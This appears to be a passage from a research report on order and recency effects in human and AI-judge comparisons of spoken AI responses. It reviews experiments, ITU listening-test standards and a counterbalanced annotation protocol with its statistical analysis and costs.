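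Broukhim and colleagues also logged how ratings changed during a trial, including reversals after both clips had played. These records could show where the advantage comes from. If listeners rate the first clip at 75 and lower that rating to 72 after hearing the second, the second clip has changed their opinion of the first. If the first rating doesn't change, the advantage must come from the rating of the second clip.

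### Other voices and spoken conversations

To test whether their results depended on using a single synthetic voice, Broukhim and colleagues repeated the audio task with three other voices and 48 new listeners, using 30 of the prompts. They found no significant difference in recency between the voices (p = .62). On another set of 30 prompts, they replaced the written conversation history with a spoken one, using either one voice or separate voices for the user and the AI system.

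| Prompts | Format | Advantage of the second response, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Voice test | Text | 5.07 |
| Voice test | Speech, original voice | 2.35 |
| Voice test | Speech, male voice from the same synthesiser | 1.47 |
| Voice test | Speech, most expressive voice | 3.27 |
| Voice test | Speech, second female voice | 1.16 |
| History test | Text | 3.69 |
| History test | Speech, written history | 1.66 |
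| History test | Speech, history in one voice | 2.49 |
| History test | Speech, history in two voices | −1.64 |

The rows for text and for speech with the original voice and written history come from the main experiment, restricted to the same prompts, so they aren't independent evidence that the effect is larger in text.

The second response had an advantage with every voice, which is encouraging, but each new voice had only 15 to 17 listeners. With roughly 320 comparisons per voice, the margin of error is about 3 points either way, so an effect twice as large with one voice as with another could easily go unnoticed.

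The history test produced the only negative figure, a small advantage for the first response when the conversation used two voices. It isn't statistically significant, and neither is the advantage for the second response when the history used one voice. The one-voice result is also less reliable because 10 of that group's 22 listeners barely varied their ratings. Recency might depend on what people hear before the first response, but these groups are too small to show it.

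### What the comparison with text can establish

The recency effect differed by 0.51 points between text and speech (p = .732). Broukhim and colleagues conclude that recency is a general problem of sequential presentation and not specific to audio. Their data support a recency effect in both formats but do not show that it is equally large in both.

The confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.4 points less recency in text than in speech to 3.4 points more. The effect in speech is 2.6 points, so the true difference could be large relative to it. Showing that the two effects agree to within one point would take about 19 times as many comparisons, or roughly 1,800 participants at 20 pairs each. This estimate assumes an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a chosen limit instead of whether it is zero.

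Broukhim and colleagues used equivalence tests to compare the rating gaps at which people declared a winner across voices. When they measured the gaps in rating points, none of the three new voices differed significantly from the original, but the tests did not establish that any of them matched it. Likewise, finding no significant difference between order effects in text and speech would not show that the effects are the same.

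The study also had no group that saw both written responses side by side from the start, so we can't tell from it whether this would reduce the advantage of the second response. Other research is mixed. In the experiments with college rooms and chocolate cakes that Basu and Savani reviewed, showing the options together weakened or removed the order effect. But the workers in Burghardt and colleagues' experiment favoured the lower of two answers even though both were on the page, so changing the display may not be enough to remove recency.

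Survey researchers expect primacy when people read options from a card and recency when they hear them, so the recency among readers is unexpected. If how the options are presented matters more than whether people read or hear them, reading responses one at a time could cause the same interruption as listening.

Broukhim and colleagues advise against assuming that a developer can avoid the problem by training a speech system on labels collected on text. The average ratings of readers and listeners favoured the same response for only 53 of the 100 prompts, which is close to chance.

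That figure exaggerates how much the format matters, because the averages are noisy. When the researchers repeatedly split each group at random on a subset of 30 prompts, the two halves agreed on the winner only 54% to 56% of the time. Half a group gives a noisier average than a whole one, so this isn't an exact baseline, but much of the disagreement between readers and listeners could be chance. There is better evidence that the format changes some preferences, because letting its effect vary between prompts improved the statistical model by more than chance would explain (p < .001).

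### Whether binary labels can be corrected

Broukhim and colleagues recommend continuous ratings for audio because, they argue, binary labels cannot be adjusted for order afterwards. That is true of a single label but not of a dataset. They are right in their milder claim that order effects in binary labels are difficult to diagnose without modelling assumptions or counterbalancing.

If listeners choose the second of two equally good clips 54% of the time, the second clip gets about four more wins in every 100 labels than it would without an order effect. Analysts can't tell from the labels which four these are, so they can't correct them individually.

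An analyst who knows the order can still correct the scores. In this example δ is −0.16, and a Bradley-Terry model with an order term can estimate it from binary labels alone if the order varies. Scale AI's leaderboard uses this kind of intercept without collecting ratings on a continuous scale.

Continuous ratings need an estimate from the whole dataset too. Suppose a listener gives the first clip 71 and the second 73. We can't tell from these two ratings whether order caused the difference. If second clips gain 2.6 points on average, the corrected ratings are 71 and 70.4, and the first clip ranks higher. But this listener's recency bias may be zero or twice the average. If it is zero, the correction could reverse a correct ranking.

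Ratings do show which pairs are close. An analyst can see that order might have decided the winner when two clips are rated 71 and 73, but almost certainly didn't when they are rated 40 and 90. Binary labels would record both pairs only as wins for the second clip. Cho and colleagues' graded choices, from "negligibly better" to "significantly better", keep some of this information.

Ratings can also measure the order effect with less data. If the differences between paired ratings are normally distributed, an analyst who counts only the winners needs about 57% more comparisons (a factor of π/2) for the same precision. The advantage shrinks or disappears if a few listeners use the extremes of the scale much more than others, because their ratings add noise to the average.

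If one system's clips always play second, neither choices nor slider ratings can separate the effect of order from the effect of quality. Varying and recording the playback order therefore matters more than replacing a choice with a slider.

### Order effects in AI judges of speech

Several recent studies report order effects in AI models that compare recordings. These results are about the models, not human listeners, but some of the models were trained on human labels, and developers can use the models' outputs to train speech systems.

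Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, audited six speech judges, five of which compare clips in pairs. They changed one property of a recording at a time and presented each pair in both orders. One test compared a concise sentence with a more detailed version. Another compared neutral and emotional readings of the same sentence by the same speaker.

| AI judge | Favoured slot, concise against detailed | Average gap between orders, neutral against emotional |
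|---|---|---|
| SpeechJudge-GRM | Second, in 91.6% of verdicts without ties | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Second, in 71.8% of trials | 0.61 |
| UniSRM | First, 64.8% | 0.80 |
| SQ-LLM | First, 56.4% | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 0.68 |

In the last column, 0 means the order made no difference and 1 means every verdict changed when the order did. UniSRM had only a moderate bias towards the first slot in one test but the largest gap between orders in the other.

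Order effects of this size can hide the preference a test is supposed to measure. SpeechJudge-GRM chose a clip that was 6 decibels louder than an otherwise identical one 54.1% of the time, averaged over both orders. Its results for the two orders differed by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points in the loudness tests. With a difference of 12 points, the louder clip would win about 60% of the time in one order and 48% in the other, so a researcher who used only the second order would conclude that the judge slightly preferred quieter clips.

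Huo and colleagues also had 15 people judge 60 of the pairs in random order, to check whether listeners shared the models' preferences. About a third of the 449 judgements were ties, which leaves roughly 295 choices. These are too few to reveal a modest order effect, because an analyst would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect only if one slot won at least 58% of the time.

Even closely related models can favour opposite positions. SpeechJudge-GRM was built from the audio model Qwen2.5-Omni. *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Omni favoured the first clip on all five criteria tested, while SpeechJudge-GRM consistently favoured the second. SpeechJudge-GRM's accuracy differed by an average of 29.4 percentage points depending on whether the correct clip came first or second. Additional training can apparently reverse a model's order effect, so hearing clips in sequence doesn't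 by itself make these models favour the later one.

SpeechJudge learned from human preferences about which recording sounded more natural. Its bias toward the second clip could have come partly from those listeners, and the model could have exaggerated it by choosing the second clip whenever it detected no difference. Other parts of the training could also have caused the bias. Checking whether the listeners favored the second clip would require a record of the order in which they heard the clips.

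Another test of SpeechJudge-GRM gave a similar result. *Multi-Dimensional Prosody Judgment For Live Streaming Speech Synthesis* (2026) reports 4,170 judgements of 417 pairs, with each pair presented in both orders. SpeechJudge-GRM gave the second clip nearly one extra point and favoured it in two thirds of judgements. The paper's own judge, Live-ProsodyJudge, showed almost no preference for either position. Its developers had kept only training verdicts that stayed the same when the clips were swapped, and had balanced how often the winning clip came first. They say they didn't test whether either step was responsible.

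The order effect can depend on the question asked as well as on the model. In *AudioJudge* (2025), GPT-4o-Audio favoured the first clip when it judged the words or the quality of speech. When it judged which of two clips was faster, it chose the second clip in both orders for 49.2% of pairs. If people behave similarly, an order effect measured on overall preference may not apply to ratings of pace or naturalness, and a developer who collects several kinds of judgement would have to measure the effect for each.

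*Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (2026) describes a test that would also work with people. The researchers give a model the same recording twice and note whether it chooses the first or the second. Because the recordings are identical, a consistent preference for one position can only come from order, as with Fechner's identical weights. Human listeners would soon notice frequent repetition, so a developer would have to scatter a few such pairs among the ordinary ones and pool the answers of many people.

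## How should a listening comparison be set up?

Engineers who test telephone lines and audio compression have compared recordings by ear for decades. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications standards, publishes methods for these comparisons. Some balance the order of the clips, while others let the listener choose it. The methods assume clips a few seconds long, so a developer comparing spoken AI responses can borrow their ways of handling order but not the whole procedure.

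### Playing pairs in both orders

ITU's *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), known as P.800, covers tests of telephone speech. This version added comparison category rating, in which listeners hear two samples and rate the second against the first.

| Second sample compared with the first | Score |
|---|---|
| Much better | 3 |
| Better | 2 |
| Slightly better | 1 |
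| About the same | 0 |
| Slightly worse | −1 |
| Worse | −2 |
| Much worse | −3 |

One sample is normally an original recording, and the other is the same recording after processing, for example by a mobile network. The processed sample comes second in half of the trials and first in the other half.

Listeners always score the second sample relative to the first, so the analyst has to reverse the sign in half of the trials before averaging. Suppose response Y averages +1.2 when it follows response X, and X averages −0.6 when it follows Y. The −0.6 means that listeners rate Y 0.6 better than X, so Y's average lead across both orders is (1.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.9.

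Averaging the scores without reversing any signs gives (1.2 − 0.6)/2 = 0.3, which is the advantage of coming second. The same scores therefore measure both the quality gap and the order effect. The 0.3 also includes any effect of the wording, because the question always asks how the second sample compares with the first.

In degradation category rating, another method in P.800, listeners always hear the original first and then rate how much worse the processed version sounds. Any order effect becomes part of the score, and later analysis cannot remove it. This may not matter when every system has the same disadvantage, but it would if one AI system's responses always came second.

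### Switching freely between clips

ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), also called BS.1534 or MUSHRA, lets the listener choose the playback order. Each trial offers up to 12 versions of one recording, including the original and some deliberately degraded copies. The listener can switch between them almost instantly and rates each on a slider from 0 to 100. According to ITU, people usually form a rough impression first, then sort the versions and finally grade them.

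Free switching works well here because all the versions contain the same sounds at the same moments. A listener can hear a syllable in one version and then in another a fraction of a second later, so memory hardly matters. The ITU recommends clips of about 10 seconds, preferably no longer than 12. It warns that with longer clips, ratings start to depend on primacy and recency, and on which passages the listener chooses to loop.

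The main voice in the text and speech experiment spoke at 158 words a minute, so 12 seconds is only about 32 words. Two one-minute AI responses also contain different words, so someone who switches after 20 seconds lands in the middle of an unrelated sentence. People need to hear most of a response to judge whether it answers the question, but free switching lets them vote after hearing ten seconds of each. It is better suited to narrower questions, such as which of two voices reads the same short sentence more naturally.

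Two AI responses also have no original to serve as a reference. A message on the Auditory mailing list, *MUSHRA test with open reference; and then without open reference*, points to BS.2132, a 2019 ITU method for comparing several clips without a reference. This method doesn't solve the problem of length.

Even with short clips, free switching doesn't make ratings independent of context. Zielinski, Hardisty and colleagues (2007) found discrepancies of up to 22% in two experiments with MUSHRA, which they attribute to two habits. Listeners spread their ratings across the scale however similar the clips are, and they space the ratings evenly even when the differences in quality are uneven. A rating of 60 can therefore represent different levels of quality in different sets of clips. *On Some Biases Encountered in Modern Audio Quality Listening Tests (Part 2)* describes both habits as prevalent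 in audio and speech tests, drawing on about fifteen years of data from various researchers.

### Rating one clip at a time

P.800 also includes absolute category rating, in which people hear one clip at a time and rate it from bad to excellent. This avoids order effects within a pair, but earlier clips can still influence later ratings.

ITU points out that if every listener hears the clips in the same order, nobody can tell whether the ratings reflect the clips or the order. Shuffling the clips separately for each listener, or using a Williams design, avoids this problem.

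Single ratings are less sensitive to small differences than direct comparisons are. The ITU gives the example of listeners who compare each of two systems only with a reference. Their ratings may show no difference between the systems, even though listeners who compared the two directly would agree on which was better. This is a serious drawback for preference data, since a reward model learns from differences between responses. But single ratings by separate groups are still a useful check on a smaller sample.

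### Hearing the first clip again

*On Some Biases Encountered in Modern Audio Quality Listening Tests* (Zielinski, Rumsey and Bech, 2008) reviewed the systematic errors in such tests and concluded that results are relative, not absolute. Broukhim and colleagues credit the review with a simple proposal for addressing order bias, which is to let listeners hear the first clip again after hearing both.

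Repeating the first clip refreshes a fading memory of it but also makes it the last one heard, so it may gain any advantage of coming last. A developer who requires the repeat still has to counterbalance, with half of the annotators hearing X, Y, X and half hearing Y, X, Y.

A developer could learn more by requiring the repeat in a random half of the trials than by studying voluntary replays, because listeners probably replay difficult pairs more often. The two halves would be equally difficult on average, so a difference in the order effect between them would come from the repeat or from chance.

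### How speech datasets handle playback order

Cho and colleagues made listening compulsory and randomised the order of the responses when they collected SpeechPref, a dataset of 20,000 comparisons. Annotators heard the user's request and both responses, and the questions appeared only after both clips had finished. They also had to explain each choice briefly. The 71 annotators first judged ten comparisons that the researchers had also judged. They could continue only if their explanations were sound and their agreement with the researchers exceeded 0.6 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

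The reward model's training loss does not account for playback order, so only the random order prevents an advantage for one playback position from systematically favoring any type of response. The dataset may also be large enough to reveal even a small advantage, if its file records the playback order for each choice.

Broukhim and colleagues logged the playback order and have published their data and code. In a small human test by Huo and colleagues, listeners answered "first", "second" or "tie". These answers refer directly to playback order, which avoids the ambiguity of labels such as A and B.

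In some audio preference data, annotators choose between texts rather than recordings. Hegde, Mahfuz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences*, had annotators listen to one clip and choose between two written descriptions of it, shown in random order. The order effect to check for is therefore the one that occurs in reading. For training, they also used existing public comparisons by four annotators, keeping only those on which all four agreed. Like the filter in HelpSteer2-Preference, this removes pairs whose labels depend on order, but only if the annotators saw different orders.

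Public arenas such as TTS Arena, a ranking of speech synthesisers that Broukhim and colleagues consulted when choosing theirs, let visitors vote on clips from two hidden systems. If visitors can play either clip first, researchers can detect an order effect in listening from the votes only when the published records include what each visitor played and when. Visitors might, for example, start with whichever clip loads faster, which could favour one system even if the clips are randomly assigned to sides.

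### A protocol for 100 pairs

Suppose a developer wants to compare spoken responses from a new model and an old one. Both models respond to the same 100 requests, and eight annotators judge each pair of responses, which makes 800 comparisons. If each annotator judges 20 pairs, the developer needs 40 annotators.

Eight annotators per pair is a compromise between reliability and cost. Broukhim and colleagues estimated the reliability of a single listener's rating at 0.312, where 1 would mean that ratings differ only because the responses do. The average of k listeners has a reliability of

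0.312k / (1 + 0.312(k − 1)),

which is 0.64 for four listeners and 0.78 for eight.

To balance the order, the developer divides the pairs into five sets of 20 and gives each set to eight annotators. For the first annotator, the software randomly picks ten pairs in which the new model's response plays first, and the old model's plays first in the other ten. The second annotator gets the same set with every order reversed. The software repeats this for the other six annotators, two at a time, with a new random choice each time. Every pair then has four annotators in each order, and every annotator hears each model first ten times. The software also shuffles the sequence of pairs for each person. If someone drops out or fails an attention check, the replacement gets the same orders.

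All the clips should be equally loud. In the test by Huo and colleagues, when two clips were identical except that one was 6 decibels louder, listeners preferred the louder one 61% of the time, counting ties as half. Counterbalancing can't correct this, because the louder clip is just as loud in either slot.

In each trial, the annotator reads the earlier conversation and hears all of the first response. They rate it on a slider from 1 to 100 with the number hidden, then hear and rate the second response. They can then replay either clip and change either rating. Finally, they choose the first response, the second, or a tie. Because annotators give the first rating before the second clip starts, the developer can use it to check for asymmetric carry-over.

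The log should record when each clip starts and stops, including replays. This shows the playback order, how much of each clip the annotator heard again, and which clip they heard last before choosing. The log should also keep every version of both ratings, not just the final ones.

Each annotator also gets one pair in which both clips are the same recording. *Can You Trust Your Ears?* reports that listeners strongly tend to hear differences between identical alternatives, and did so in every published test the author could analyse. Many annotators may therefore pick a winner even when they can choose a tie. Forty such choices can reveal only a very large order effect, so the developer would have to pool them over many batches.

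### The analysis with and without an order term

Suppose nobody calls a tie, and the new model wins 216 of 400 comparisons (54%) when it plays first and 248 of 400 (62%) when it plays second. Overall it wins 464 of 800, or 58%.

An analysis without an order term uses only the 58%, which corresponds to a quality gap of 0.32 in log-odds. With an order term, the calculation is

d = (0.160 + 0.490)/2 = 0.325

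δ = (0.160 − 0.490)/2 = −0.165.

Adding the order term hardly changes the estimated quality gap, because the balanced design has already removed nearly all of the bias. The term also shows that annotators favoured the second clip, which would win about 54% of the time if the two responses were equally good. The 95% confidence interval for δ runs from −0.31 to −0.02, so the true advantage could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate. The interval would probably be wider if the calculation allowed for differences between annotators.

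The order term matters much more if the balance fails, for instance because of a software error. The table keeps the same win rates, 54% and 62%, and changes only how often the new model plays second.

| New model plays second | New model's wins out of 800 | Quality gap without order term | Quality gap with order term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of trials | 464 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 75% of trials | 480 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
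| 100% of trials | 496 | 0.49 | Impossible to estimate |

Leaving out the order term exaggerates the new model's lead by about a quarter when the new model plays second in three quarters of trials, and by about half when it plays second in every trial.

The ratings allow the same comparison. Suppose response X deserves 71, response Y deserves 68, and coming second adds 3 points. On average, annotators who hear X first give both responses 71, and those who hear Y first give Y 68 and X 74. The average gap is (0 + 6)/2 = 3 points, which is correct even without an order term. If four annotators hear each order and one who heard X first drops out, the simple average rises to 3.4, but an order term estimated from all the pairs would bring it back to 3.

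For a single pair, chance matters much more than this. If each rating has about 19 points of unexplained variation, as in the text and speech experiment, the margin of error for the gap with eight annotators is also about 19 points. For the order effect, measured over all 800 comparisons, it is about 1.9 points. An order effect of 2.6 points, that experiment's estimate for speech, would be statistically significant nearly four times in five.

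An analyst can also compare which predicts annotators' choices better, the clip that played second or the clip they heard last. The result would only be suggestive, because annotators decide when to replay a clip.

### What each part costs in time

Audio trials in the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues took 136 seconds on average, compared with 79 seconds for text. At that rate, 800 audio comparisons take about 30 hours of annotators' time. The table assumes 40-second clips of about 105 words, and 5 seconds for each slider.

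| Item | Annotators' time | Included in the 30 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing both clips in full | 17.8 hours | Yes |
| Two slider ratings as well as a choice | 2.2 hours | Yes |
| Replaying the first clip in 23% of trials | Up to 2.1 hours | Yes |
| Balancing the order | None | – |
| Logging playback and ratings | None | – |
| One attention check per annotator | 1.5 hours | No |
| One identical pair per annotator | 1.5 hours | No |
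| Compulsory repeat of the first clip in every trial | 8.9 hours | No |

Without the compulsory repeat, the total annotator time is about 33 hours, or 50 minutes each, which is within the one-hour session that Broukhim and colleagues consider practical. At the $12 an hour they paid, the labels would cost about $400 before platform fees. The repeat would add more than a quarter to the time, whereas balancing and logging only take some programming.

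Using fewer annotators would reduce the work most. Broukhim and colleagues suggest letting an AI model rate the spoken responses first, then assigning two people to pairs whose AI ratings differ by more than 9 points and three people to the rest. Three people can't divide evenly between two orders, so two and four would be better. If half of the pairs fell into each group, the job would take 300 comparisons and about 11 hours. But the average of two listeners has a reliability of only 0.48, so this approach would suit a large training set better than a test in which each pair's result matters.
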